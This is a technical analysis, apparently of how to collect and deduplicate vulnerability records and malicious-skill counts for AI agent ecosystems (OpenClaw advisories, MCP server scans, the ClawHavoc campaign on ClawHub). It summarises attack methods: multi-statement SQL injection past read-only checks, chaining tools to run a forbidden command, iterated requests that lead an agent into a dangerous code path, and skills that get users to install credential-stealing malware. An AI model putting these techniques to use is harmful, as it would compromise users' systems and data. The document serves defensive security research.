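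The NVD search couldn't have found any of the 170 advisories in VulnCheck's request until a CNA assigned them CVEs. Gamblin's tracker had them within an hour. However, ClawSec covers more than one project and rates how easily an attacker could exploit each flaw in an agent, which a list of advisories and CVEs doesn't include. But its documented format for NVD entries has no field for the fixed version, the detail Gamblin had to add.

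ClawSec has since closed part of this gap. According to Prompt Security's *clawsec-feed* documentation for version 0.0.11, the list now also includes "provisional" GitHub advisories that don't have CVEs yet. This makes matching more important, because ClawSec has to replace the provisional entry when the flaw gets a CVE, or the flaw will be in the list twice. An approved user report about the same flaw would add a third entry.

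The documentation also includes a short script that checks a user's installed skills against the list, but its matching is too loose. It searches for each installed skill's name anywhere in the list of affected skills and ignores version numbers. In the documentation's sample entry, the affected skill is "helper-plus", versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1. The script would warn a user who has an unrelated skill called "helper", as well as a user who has already updated helper-plus to a safe version.

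### Matching records by identifier

MCPThreatHive merges names that are spelled alike, which can join flaws whose numbers differ by one digit. OpenClaw's records allow a stricter method, because nearly all of them cite the advisory they are about. It has five steps:

1. Write every identifier in one form. GCVE puts the whole of GHSA-3CW3-5VXW-G2H3 in capitals, for example, while GitHub uses small letters after the prefix. Extract identifiers from web addresses too. After that, two identifiers match only if every character is the same.
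2. Link each record to any identifier that it declares as an alias. If it has a notice that it duplicates another record, link it to that one as well.
3. If a record cites exactly one of the project's own advisories, link it to that advisory. If it cites several, make no link.
4. Put all records that are connected by links into one group, including those connected only through a third record. Each group counts as one flaw.
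5. Choose as the main record the advisory that the others refer to. Keep withdrawn records as pointers, so that a search for the old identifier leads to the main record, but don't count them or send alerts about them.

The third step needs its restriction because some records cover many flaws. A notice by Germany's federal cybersecurity office, BSI (2026), cites separate OpenClaw advisories under the single number WID-SEC-2026-0948. If the program treated each citation as a link, the fourth step would merge all those flaws into one.

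For the gateway flaw, the steps give this result:

| Record | Link | Role in the group |
|---|---|---|
| GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3 | declares CVE-2026-41342 as an alias | main record |
| CVE-2026-41342, official record | cites GHSA-3cw3 | second identifier |
| CVE-2026-41342, OSV's copy | declares GHSA-3cw3 as an alias | another copy of the CVE |
| GHSA-gv2f-q4wp-fvh5 | its withdrawal notice names GHSA-3cw3 | pointer |

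The flaw therefore has two valid identifiers and one pointer. OSV's *CVE-2026-41342* (2026) and the current GitHub advisory each list the other's identifier as an alias, so today the aliases and the notice would be enough to link the records.

On 25 April, the third step would have joined all three records by their citations. The CVE record already cited GHSA-3cw3, and GHSA-gv2f was a copy of the CVE record. A program that relied on GitHub's own links would have counted two flaws until May, because GHSA-gv2f had no withdrawal notice yet and GHSA-3cw3 probably had no alias.

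The tracker could have used the same step. It lists GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78 without a CVE, although its entry for CVE-2026-28363 cites GHSA-3c6h as the advisory. The flaw let a command skip the user's approval if it used a shortened form of a forbidden option. Three entries become one if these two are linked by citation and GHSA-8j9w, which is labelled a duplicate in its title, is added. The three have severity ratings of critical, high and medium, so the flaw's priority could vary widely if a collector picked one at random.

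This group also shows why the oldest record shouldn't automatically be the main one. The tracker dates the duplicate to 24 February and the original to 3 March, probably because it takes one date from the project's page and the other from GitHub's central database.

### Similar titles and shared fixes

Titles are a poor basis for matching records. The tracker gives CVE-2026-27009 and CVE-2026-27485 the same title, about a script hidden in the assistant's name or picture. The first is classified as CWE-79, which fits the title, but the second is classified as CWE-61, which concerns links between files. A person or program probably copied the wrong title into the second record, and merging the two would hide a real flaw.

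CVE-2026-28464 and CVE-2026-28475 are harder to judge because both are timing attacks on the same kind of token. The first was fixed in version 2026.2.12 and the second in 2026.2.13, and their records cite different advisories. The second may be a new flaw or part of the first that an incomplete fix left behind. The five steps keep them separate, which is right unless someone reads the code and finds that they are the same flaw.

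A shared fix seems to be much stronger evidence that two advisories describe the same flaw, but it isn't conclusive. Developers record each change to a project's code as a commit with its own long identifier, and advisories often link to the commit that repaired the flaw. Ma and colleagues used shared fixes to merge records for LiLCVE. However, one commit can repair two flaws. For example, a developer might rewrite the function that unpacks downloaded archives so that it keeps files inside the right folder and also rejects archives that would fill the disk. Both advisories would link to the same commit, even though the flaws have different effects and an attacker could use either without the other.

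Automatic conversion can make this much worse. According to the GitHub advisory, the gateway flaw was fixed in a commit beginning d6affb17, but OSV's copy of the CVE lists one beginning f9b10792. OSV derived it from the version number, so it is evidently the commit for the whole 2026.3.28 release. Any other flaw fixed in that release would get the same commit if OSV converted its record the same way.

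The tracker lists 17 CVEs whose titles give 2026.2.14 as the fixed version. They include a command approval bypass, a flaw in a login procedure and a way to crash the program with a large media file. If OSV converted all 17 records like this, a program that linked records by commit would merge them into a single flaw. A user would see one entry instead of 17, and might decide from its severity that the update could wait.

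Matching records by commit can also miss duplicates, because one flaw can be fixed in several commits. GitLab's *GHSA-wwwc-f646-vj2j* (2026) lists three commits for a single OpenClaw flaw, and a record that cited only one of them might not match a record that cited another. A collector can still use shared commits to find pairs of records for a person to compare, as long as it doesn't merge them automatically. Leaving two records of one flaw separate adds a few minutes of reading, but a wrong merge can remove a flaw from the list without anyone noticing.

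## Scanning the code of 19,000 MCP servers

Matching records by identifier helps only with flaws that somebody has reported, and many flaws in small projects never get into a database. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that a search of the NVD for "MCP" in February 2026 returned 116 CVEs, of which 35 were vulnerabilities in open-source MCP servers. A second search, through the advisories and issues of 100 servers' repositories, found 18 more, all in issues. The NVD search had therefore missed about a third of these 53 publicly described flaws, and neither search could find flaws that nobody had noticed.

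A collector can look for those in the code itself. Language models have made this much easier, but somebody still has to check what they find. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from finding potential issues to "assessing which ones are real".

### From 17,558 findings to 93

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company TrendAI scanned about 19,000 open-source MCP servers from GitHub. They gave a Gemini model tools for reading source code and asked it to find all possible vulnerabilities. It flagged 17,558. In every report they sampled, the model had treated a merely potential problem as a vulnerability, although they had told it not to in the prompt.

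They then used a stricter prompt to have the same model remove hallucinations and unproven cases, which left just over 15,000 findings. They drew 2,287 of these at random and had another model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, check them against the code. It kept 438. Oliveira and Fiser reviewed all of those by hand and confirmed 93 as exploitable.

| Stage | Findings left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
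| First scan (Gemini) | 17,558 | about 3.5% or more |
| Second pass (Gemini) | just over 15,000 | about 4.1% or more |
| Check of a random 2,287 (Claude) | 438 | 21.2% |
| Review by hand | 93 | all, if the reviewers were right |

The 21.2% is 93/438. The 4.1% is 93/2,287, and it is a minimum because nobody reviewed the findings that Claude discarded. Applying the 4.1% rate to 15,000 findings gives about 610 real flaws, or 3.5% of the original 17,558.

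With Claude's check, a reviewer had to read about five findings for each real flaw, instead of 25 without it. Gemini removed only 15% of its own findings on the second pass, while Claude removed 81% of the findings it checked. Models may be bad at checking their own findings, but the two passes weren't a controlled comparison, so the instructions could also explain some of the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025. With a stronger model, more than 21% of the remaining findings might well be real.

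### Why the reviewers rejected the rest

Oliveira and Fiser classified 56.4% of the 438 rejected findings as describing real code but ignoring the context in which it runs. In some, the model had found an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert their own commands into a database query. The attacker could use it to change the database, but the server already let its users do that. Others concerned servers that run on the user's computer and take instructions only from programs there. An attacker who can send such instructions has usually already broken into the computer and doesn't need the flaw.

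Another 17% were reports that a server had no authentication (a check on who is using it). Oliveira and Fiser had told the model to ignore missing authentication because it is so common among MCP servers. A further 5.3% were real flaws that an attacker was very unlikely to exploit.

Some of the rejections are debatable. About 42 of the findings in the largest category would let an attacker run code. Oliveira and Fiser describe how an attacker could do this even when the server accepts only local instructions. The attacker would take over a misconfigured service that passes requests to a language model, substitute a malicious model, and use it to call the vulnerable server on the user's machine. If half of those 42 findings counted as exploitable, precision would rise from 21% to 26%.

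Among the 93 confirmed flaws, SQL injection was the most common type (26%), followed by remote code execution (22.5%) and path traversal (19%).

### The estimate of 770

Oliveira and Fiser multiply their 4.1% by 19,000 and conclude that there are about 770 exploitable vulnerabilities, or about 4% of repositories. But 4.1% is a share of findings, so they should have multiplied it by the 15,000 findings, which gives about 610. The error is fairly small only because the number of findings happened to be close to the number of repositories.

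Their full range, 600 to 1,650, allows for sampling error, reviewers' mistakes and real flaws that Claude discarded. The same correction lowers it to roughly 470 to 1,300. The article describes the range as a number of vulnerabilities in one place and a number of vulnerable repositories in another, but these numbers would be equal only if no repository had more than one vulnerability.

The number of vulnerable repositories is harder to work out. The 93 flaws apparently lie in 68 repositories, about 1.4 in each. Dividing 610 by this ratio gives about 450 repositories, but that is a maximum because the sample contained only 15% of the findings and would usually include just one or two of a repository's flaws. If every vulnerable repository had five flaws, the sample would still contain about 1.4 from each repository it reached, and the 610 flaws would lie in only about 120 repositories. The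 scan therefore suggests that between 0.6% and 2.4% of the 19,000 are vulnerable, before allowing for any flaws it missed.

### The 1,849 discarded findings

Claude discarded 1,849 of the 2,287 findings, and nobody checked how many of the discarded findings were real flaws. Oliveira and Fiser assume that Claude kept between 60% and 100% of the real flaws. At 60%, it would have discarded 62 real flaws, or about one in 30 of the discarded findings. If one in 20 had been real, Claude would have kept only about 50% of the real flaws, which is below the range they considered.

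Reading a random sample of the discards would have narrowed the estimate of recall, as it would for advisories that a keyword search rejects. If a sample of 200 had contained no real flaws, all 1,849 discards would probably contain at most 28, which would put recall at 77% or more. Reading those 200 would have taken less than half as much work as the 438 they reviewed.

In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many real flaws their filters discarded. Their scanner, SCAN-MCP, produced 150 reports on a sample of 100 servers, and they confirmed 124. With the filters off, it produced 519 reports, of which 168 were real. The filters kept 74% of the flaws that the scanner could find. A reviewer would have had to read 369 more reports to find the other 44.

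Even a perfect check of the discards would say nothing about flaws that the first model never flagged.

### "Confirmed" in a later article

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* uses the same scan to examine whether popular servers are safer. It matches 9,695 servers with public directory listings and reports 4,982 "confirmed" security issues in 2,259 servers. The article mentions the first study's manual review but describes no new one. In the first study, only 438 findings passed the Claude check and only 93 passed the manual review, so most of the 4,982 can't have passed either check there.

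The total also includes 2,054 cases of missing authentication, which the first study didn't count as a vulnerability. TrendAI leaves out servers whose only problem is missing authentication, but counts it as an additional issue on servers that have another problem. Only 2,642 of the issues are in categories that the article labels as vulnerabilities. If 21% of these were real, which was the rate after the Claude check, there would be about 560 real vulnerabilities.

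The article's main conclusion is that the average number of issues hardly varies with a server's stars. If most of the issues are false alarms, they could hide a real difference between popular and obscure servers. A collector that treated every "confirmed" issue as a vulnerability would add thousands of unverified findings to its database.

### A scan of 19 popular servers

Simpler scanners search for suspicious text without using a model. getcommit.dev's *We Scanned 19 MCP Servers. Here's What We Found* describes one that looks for 14 patterns, such as passwords in the code or commands built from variable text, and scores each repository from 0 to 100. In April 2026 it produced 862 findings for 19 servers and related projects, but getcommit.dev checked them all by hand and found that most were false alarms.

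Eight repositories scored 100, but none of them had a confirmed critical flaw in its production code. Many of the matches were in test files, where a fake password or a dangerous-looking command is normal. The one repository with a confirmed critical flaw, executeautomation/mcp-database-server, scored 73.

That server is meant to let users only read from a MySQL database, so it checks that each request begins with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data. But its settings allow several commands in one request, so an attacker can send a harmless SELECT followed by a semicolon and a command that deletes a table, and the server will run both. The scanner recognised the setting that allows this, `multipleStatements: true`. It also found the same text in benborla/mcp-server-mysql, which scored 100, but there the text was harmless because it was in test scripts and a bundled library, and the production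 code never turned the setting on.

The score adds up findings, so a large project with many tests easily reaches 100, while a small one with a single dangerous line may not. A team that investigated only repositories with the maximum score would have reviewed eight sets of false alarms and missed the flaw in the database server.

The manual check doesn't prove that the eight are safe either. getcommit.dev left possible flaws in two of them for further inspection, including Amazon's awslabs/mcp. AWS has since fixed a security problem in that project's MySQL server, though the problem may have been introduced after the scan.

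### An advisory without a CVE

getcommit.dev reported the database server's flaw on 6 April as GHSA-2gc7-7mj4-79wg and gave it a severity of 8.8. The maintainer didn't reply, and a week later getcommit.dev published the details. The advisory was still in triage when the article appeared, and the flaw had no CVE. A collector that relied on the NVD and GitHub's advisory database would probably not have found it, although anybody could read how the attack worked.

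Other MCP servers with similar flaws did get CVEs:

| Flaw | Severity | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| executeautomation, MySQL | 8.8 | advisory in triage, no CVE (April 2026) |
| executeautomation, PostgreSQL | 8.1 | CVE-2025-59333 |
| ProxySQL, read-only tool | 7.5 | CVE-2026-48774 |
| designcomputer/mysql_mcp_server | 2.1 | CVE-2026-11529 |

OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes the same weak check for SELECT in the same project, but for PostgreSQL databases. According to that record, other database servers may be affected, so a reader could have suspected the MySQL flaw, but a program would have had no separate record to match. OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026) describes a supposedly read-only tool in ProxySQL that also accepted several commands at once after checking the first word and a list of forbidden text.

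The flaw in designcomputer/mysql_mcp_server shows how much the reporting route matters. In *Submit #836490* (2026), the researcher BlackBird_BB reported to VulDB, a CNA, on 24 May that the program put a table name from the request straight into a database command. OSV's *CVE-2026-11529* (2026) shows that VulDB published a CVE 15 days later. This flaw, with a severity of 2.1, got a CVE while one with a severity of 8.8 was waiting for a maintainer to answer.

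The April scan had given the designcomputer server a score of 8 and the label "low risk". That label is defensible given the CVE's severity score. But BlackBird_BB points out that such servers typically connect to the database with full privileges, so the damage could be greater than the score suggests.

### Code analysers and risk scores in MCP-in-SoS

*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) studied 222 Python servers with more than 100 stars each. It used two programs, CodeQL and Joern, that convert code into a structure an analyst can query. A query can check, for example, whether text from a user can reach a database command, which is more precise than searching for suspicious words. A third scanner, from Cisco, read up to five files per repository for some of the servers.

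The programs produced 15,962 findings and flagged 191 of the 222 repositories, or 86%. They averaged 72 findings per repository, compared with fewer than one in the TrendAI scan. Much of the gap comes from different definitions. Nearly 46% of these findings are for missing authorization (a check on what a user may do) or missing authentication, and Oliveira and Fiser had told their model to ignore servers without such checks.

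Kumar and colleagues don't report how many of the findings were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the 54 Joern queries, and the team revised them until they ran without errors, but a query that runs without errors can still match harmless code. At least some of the flaws are real, because the team sent maintainers reports that included working attacks. The 86% is therefore the share of servers that the programs flagged, and the share that is vulnerable is unknown.

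The paper then ranks the findings by risk:

risk = LA × LE × MI × TS × CC

LA is the likelihood of the attack, LE is the likelihood of successful exploitation, MI is the number of stages at which developers can introduce the mistake, TS is the typical severity, and CC is the number of possible consequences. The team filled a few gaps by hand but otherwise took all five values from MITRE's general descriptions of weaknesses and attacks, so a false report of SQL injection gets the same score as a real one.

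A repository's score combines the typical risk of its findings with log₁₀(N + 1), where N is the number of findings. Going from nine findings to 99 doubles the logarithm, even if all the extra findings are false. The ranking can help a reviewer decide where to start, but a rating of "High" or "Very High", which 66% of the flagged servers received, doesn't mean that anyone has found a way to attack the server.

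### Running the attack

The strongest check is to run the server in isolation and try the attack. Zha and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. A candidate is a possible flaw that has passed some automatic tests. It becomes a reported finding once a model has outlined an attack and predicted a visible effect, such as a new file. It counts as confirmed only if a person carries out the attack and sees that effect.

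SCAN-MCP also looks for attacks that combine several tools. One server had a tool that ran commands but refused dangerous ones, and another that wrote files. An attacker could use the second tool to write a forbidden command into a file, then use the first to run the file. A scanner that reads one tool at a time would miss this. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 such combinations, and the last tool did not produce the attack's effect on its own in any of them.

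They applied the same test to other scanners' reports on the 100 servers:

| Scanner | Confirmed / reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, fixed rules | 27/141 | 19% |
| A.I.G, model-based, from Tencent | 70/191 | 37% |
| A language model alone | 64/126 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | 124/150 | 83% |

A model alone reached 51% precision here, compared with about 4% in the TrendAI scan. The models and prompts differed, and so did the definition of a vulnerability. Zha and colleagues count a tool that runs any command it receives, while getcommit.dev accepted a similar tool as working "by design". A precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as a vulnerability. Some projects make this easier to decide by stating their security guarantees. For example, Database MCP's *database-mcp 0.7.0* treats SQL from the AI assistant as untrusted, so any way around its read-only mode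 is a vulnerability.

SCAN-MCP's full run covered 10,121 servers and produced 27,123 reports. Zha and colleagues don't claim that 83% of these, or more than 22,000, are vulnerabilities. The sample had 1.5 reports per server and the full run had 2.7, partly because servers with 50 or more tools contributed nearly a third of the full run's tool-combination reports and none of the sample's. Several reports can also describe the same underlying mistake.

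*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also automates the attack. It uses CodeQL to trace a path from a tool's input to a dangerous operation, and a model then writes a request that might make an agent use that path. If the attack fails, the system changes the request and tries again. In one case the agent kept turning the harmful text into an ordinary file name, and the attack succeeded only in the eighth round.

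The system scanned 39,884 repositories and found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, each with an observed effect. When the paper appeared, 67 of them had CVEs, so scanning can also add to the databases that other collectors read. But the system looks for only three types of flaw and leaves out SQL injection, the most common type in the TrendAI study. It also can't test servers that need an outside service to start.

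Sun and colleagues report that the system detected 120 of 130 known vulnerable servers, a recall of 92%. But the system had discovered 67 of those servers itself, so detecting them again is weak evidence of its recall. If all ten misses were among the other 63, recall on those was 53/63, or 84%.

### Which results belong in a threat database

A collector could store all of these results, as long as it records how strong the evidence is:

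| Evidence | Examples | Type of entry |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern or a model flagged the code | the 17,558 first findings; the 862 from 19 servers; all 15,962 in MCP-in-SoS | unverified lead |
| The finding also passed a second automated check | the 438 that Claude kept; SCAN-MCP's 27,123 reports | unverified lead, to check sooner |
| A person read the code and confirmed the flaw | the 93; the flaw in executeautomation's server | vulnerability |
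| Somebody ran the attack and saw the effect | SCAN-MCP's 124; VIPER-MCP's 106 | vulnerability, with steps to repeat the attack |

The collector should include a confirmed flaw even if it has no CVE. It can assign the flaw its own identifier, as ClawSec does for user reports, and add the CVE as an alias if one is issued later.

Leads should stay out of alerts and totals. Each should include the file, line and exact version of the code, so that a reviewer can find the code quickly and the program can drop the lead if the developer removes that code. A lead may be worth keeping even if testers can't reproduce the attack, because some of SCAN-MCP's 26 unconfirmed reports needed a login or storage service that the testers didn't have. A public database should withhold the details of serious leads until the maintainer has had time to respond, since attackers can check them too.

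The evidence for the 93 flaws from the TrendAI scan is good enough to count them as vulnerabilities. But Oliveira and Fiser name only seven of the 68 repositories and don't say which repository each flaw is in, so a collector couldn't turn their article into a usable record for any of the flaws.

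## Counting malicious skills in the ClawHub marketplace

The scans of MCP servers looked for programmers' mistakes. A malicious skill usually gets no CVE, because it is an attack, not a mistake in a product. OpenClaw's hundreds of advisories can't be used to count malicious skills either, since they describe flaws in OpenClaw itself.

In early 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) noted that the attackers needed no technical exploit because they persuaded users to install the malware. A collector has to find such skills through marketplace crawls, security companies' reports and lists of skills that marketplaces have removed. These sources share no identifier like a CVE number, and their totals for early February alone range from about 230 to 1,184.

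### The ClawHavoc campaign

At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January 2026 and posed as a trading bot for the betting site Polymarket. A few similar skills followed, and on 31 January an account called hightower6eu started uploading hundreds. The skills' instructions usually told users to first install another program, which was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

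The security company Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes how the researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which belonged to ClawHavoc. The other six used different methods. One, a weather tool called rankaj, sent a settings file with the user's access keys to an outside address.

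On 3 February, a GitHub notice announced that people had removed the skills by hand. Two days later, Antiy still found 60 packages from one account, which users had downloaded 14,285 times. ClawHub has since added automatic scanning, but Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found five unblocked malicious skills in an analysis covering February to May. OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

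### Why the totals differ

Timing explains some of the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw 'skill' targets crypto users on ClawHub* took a count of at least 14 skills from an early version of OpenSourceMalware's report. After two updates, Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* took a count of 386 from the same report. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gave a figure in between. But the highest total isn't the latest one:

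| Source | Total | Date | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThaiCERT | more than 230 | 27 January to 1 February | skills on ClawHub and GitHub |
| Koi | 341 | 1 February | malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub |
| OpenSourceMalware | 386 | 3 February | skills from seven accounts |
| Antiy | 1,184 | 5 February | packages in ClawHub's historical repository |
| Koi, updated | 824 | 16 February | malicious skills found as ClawHub grew past 10,700 |

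OpenSourceMalware and Antiy both break their totals down by account, which shows where most of the gap between them comes from:

| Account | OpenSourceMalware | Antiy |
|---|---|---|
| hightower6eu | 354 | 677 |
| sakaen736jih | not listed | 390 |
| moonshine-100rze | not listed | 60 |
| jordanprater | 16 | 10 |
| zaycv | 8 | 19 |
| aslaep123 | 4 | 14 |
| all others | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 386 | 1,184 |

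Antiy's list has 798 more packages than OpenSourceMalware's. Of these, 450 come from two accounts that OpenSourceMalware doesn't list, and 323 come from hightower6eu. Antiy doesn't say whether it counts two versions of one skill as two packages, but doing so could explain why hightower6eu's total nearly doubled in two days. Antiy also found fewer packages from jordanprater than OpenSourceMalware did, so its list can't include every package on OpenSourceMalware's.

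OpenSourceMalware's total includes at least one skill that it didn't consider malicious. It lists two skills from the account danman60, but marks one of them, tesla-skill, as harmless so far. The total therefore partly counts what suspicious accounts uploaded.

Paganini (2026), in *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days*, cites the same report for a total of more than 400. He may have added the report's two waves of 28 and 386 skills. That sum would count some skills twice, because the 386 include skills by aslaep123, who published in the first wave.

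The count also depends on the detection rules. *ClawdPwned* judged 49 of 2,556 ClawHub skills (2%) likely to be malicious, while Koi found 12% in a marketplace of about the same size. Unit 42 cites an estimate of 17% from another security company, Bitdefender. *ClawdPwned* may have collected its skills before the mass upload, but it also tested them against OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, while Koi looked for malware.

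Later papers mixed these figures up. *ASTELD* (2026) credits Koi's 824 to Bitdefender. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for "over 800" malicious skills, roughly 20% of the marketplace, and *SkillGate* (2026) gives the same 20% for Antiy's 1,184. By Koi's figures, 824 out of more than 10,700 skills is less than 8%. That isn't a true share either, because the 824 probably include skills that ClawHub removed before it grew to that size.

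### One attacker's skill under seven counting rules

The account hightower6eu uploaded many copies of a skill called auto-updater, each with a random ending added to its name, as in auto-updater-161ks. OpenSourceMalware's report lists 28 of them by name, although a summary table in the report gives the count as "31+". Koi's list includes 26 of the 28.

The attacker's next two actions are invented for this example. He published a second version of ten of the copies. After moderators banned the account and removed everything, he uploaded 12 of the original copies, unchanged, from a new account. Each copy contains its own name, so no two of the 28 are identical.

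One counting rule uses a content hash, a short code calculated from a file or package. Identical files have the same hash, and even a small change produces a different one.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each attack design | all copies use the same trick | 1 |
| Each account | the old one and the new one | 2 |
| Each skill still available | the 12 new uploads | 12 |
| Each name | the 28 original names | 28 |
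| Each content hash | 28 + 10 new versions | 38 |
| Each combination of account and name | 28 + 12 | 40 |
| Each uploaded version | 28 + 10 + 12 | 50 |

All seven totals are correct. Moderators need the 12 because they still have to remove those pages. Someone who installed a copy in January needs the full list of 50 to check whether theirs is on it. An analyst who wants to know how many different attacks exist needs the total from the first rule, since the 50 copies all use the same attack.

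Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), counts each combination of account and name as one skill. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand but didn't have time to review everything its scanner flagged. *MalSkillBench* (2026) reports on 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub, of which 607 (86%) contained instructions for users to install a fake prerequisite. A few large campaigns therefore dominate the collection, and a scanner that recognised only the fake prerequisite trick would score well on it.

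### Crawls of whole marketplaces

For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, in December 2025. They matched copies across the two sites by repository address and removed identical files by content hash. They also dropped very short skills, skills that weren't in English and 7,353 whose repositories no longer existed. That left 31,132 skills.

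The missing repositories account for 65% of the skills that Liu and colleagues removed, so duplicates account for at most about a third. They acknowledge that the missing repositories could bias the results, because marketplaces and users are more likely to remove malicious skills.

They report that 26.1% of the remaining skills have at least one vulnerability. They count deliberate attacks, careless programming and risky behaviour, such as asking for too many permissions, as vulnerabilities because their scanner couldn't reliably tell these apart. The 26.1% therefore doesn't measure the share of malicious skills or the share with exploitable mistakes. On 200 skills that people had labelled, the scanner had a precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5% under this broad definition.

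*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) reports a crawl of the same two marketplaces a month later that looked only for deliberate attacks. Of 98,380 skills, 4,287 matched suspicious patterns. The team ran each of these in isolation with fake passwords, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two reviewers confirmed 157 of those as malicious, or 0.16% of the crawl, compared with 26.1% for "vulnerabilities" in December. One attacker had made 54.1% of the 157. The team reported all of the malicious skills, and the marketplaces removed them.

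The count of 157 is a minimum. In a sample of 413 rejected candidates, reviewers found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed, which suggests about 80 among all the rejected candidates. Another 93.2% contained code that the test never triggered, and the paper doesn't report how much of it would have done harm. *MalSkills* (2026) also found a low rate. Its scanner flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills crawled from seven marketplaces, and reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious, or about 0.27% of all the skills crawled.

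The wording of these studies can cause errors in automated collection. *Do Not Mention This to the User* counts 632 "vulnerabilities" in the 157 malicious skills, but these are deliberate attack techniques. A collector that searched for the word would file them with ordinary bugs. The collector should store "malicious" and "vulnerable" in separate fields, because a skill can be both, and users should delete a malicious skill but can update a vulnerable one.

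### How far scanners disagree

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared scanners on a larger collection in *Context Matters*, apparently the same study as *Malicious Or Not*. They downloaded 296,389 skills from ClawHub, two other marketplaces and GitHub, then removed copies with the same content hash, about a fifth of the total, which left 238,180. Copies that differed by even one character, like those of auto-updater, would still count separately.

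On ClawHub, the share of skills that failed a scan ranged from 16.7% with Cisco's scanner to 41.9% with OpenClaw's own. On another marketplace, Skills.sh, five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one scanner, and all five flagged just 33. A collector could therefore report 31% or 0.1% of the same skills as suspicious, depending on whether it required a flag from one scanner or from all five.

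Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, a study by the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, found a similar pattern among 67,453 ClawHub skills on 31 May. ClawHub's automated review, in which a language model weighs the scanners' results and other information, rated 25,504 skills suspicious and 206 malicious. Three kinds of scanner supplied evidence:

| Scanner | What it mainly examines | Share of all skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 malicious |
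|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | files, using about 70 antivirus programs | 7.75% | 150 |
| Static analysis | suspicious patterns in code and text | 6.57% | 26 |
| SkillSpector | instructions and the powers a skill asks for | 48.71% | 14 |

Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Koc and colleagues argue that this reflects differences in what each scanner examines, not just poor scanners. SkillSpector might flag a useful email tool because it can read private messages, while VirusTotal finds no known malware in it. Counting only the skills that all three scanners flag would therefore exclude many real attacks along with the false alarms.

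The 206 aren't all malware either. One is a browser tool that openly advertises bypassing websites' bot checks. ClawHub can reasonably ban it even if it doesn't harm the person who installs it. Fifty of the 206 had not been flagged by any scanner, so the review must have relied on other information for those, such as where the skills came from. Koc and colleagues warn against treating any of these verdicts as the truth, because people haven't checked them all.

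### Adding the rest of the project

Many skills belong to larger software projects, and code that looks dangerous on its own may make sense within the project. A skill that deletes files is less surprising in a disk-cleaning project than in a weather app. To test how much this context matters, Holzbauer and colleagues randomly selected 3,000 cases that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had flagged as serious, and could examine 2,887 of them. A language model then read parts of each project's description and code, after which only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

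This is strong evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but 0.52% isn't the share of skills that are malicious, because the sample contained only flagged skills. The count could also miss harmful skills in ordinary projects, since a case remained suspicious only if the whole project looked suspicious and the skill fitted in with it. Two researchers checked 18 of the flagged repositories by hand and found them all harmless, but a sample that small is compatible with a malicious share of up to about 15%.

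The test also left out ClawHub, where skills have no surrounding GitHub project to compare them with. We therefore can't use the results to determine how many of ClawHub's warnings are false, or whether this method would have helped against ClawHavoc.

### What to keep after a skill disappears

When a marketplace deletes a skill and bans its author, the page with the evidence usually goes too. A later reader has only what somebody saved. The published information about rankaj, the weather tool, shows which details are useful and how easily they get lost:

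| Field | What Koi and Antiy published | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Name | rankaj | finds the skill in other reports |
| Version | 1.0.0 | shows whether an installed copy is affected |
| Publisher | not given | distinguishes skills with the same name and links the attacker's other uploads |
| Content hash | for one file, index.js | finds identical copies under other names |
| Dates | reported in early February; upload and removal dates not given | shows who could have installed it |
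| Evidence | the code that sends the settings file away | lets somebody else check the verdict |

Koi's full list of 341 skills gives only their names. Some are as ordinary as "update", so a collector that used this list could flag an honest developer's skill that was later given the same name. Names also change when they are copied. Koi and OpenSourceMalware list one of the first malicious skills as polymarket-traiding-bot, but the English version of Antiy's report, an AI translation, corrects the spelling in its timeline. An exact search for either spelling would miss the other.

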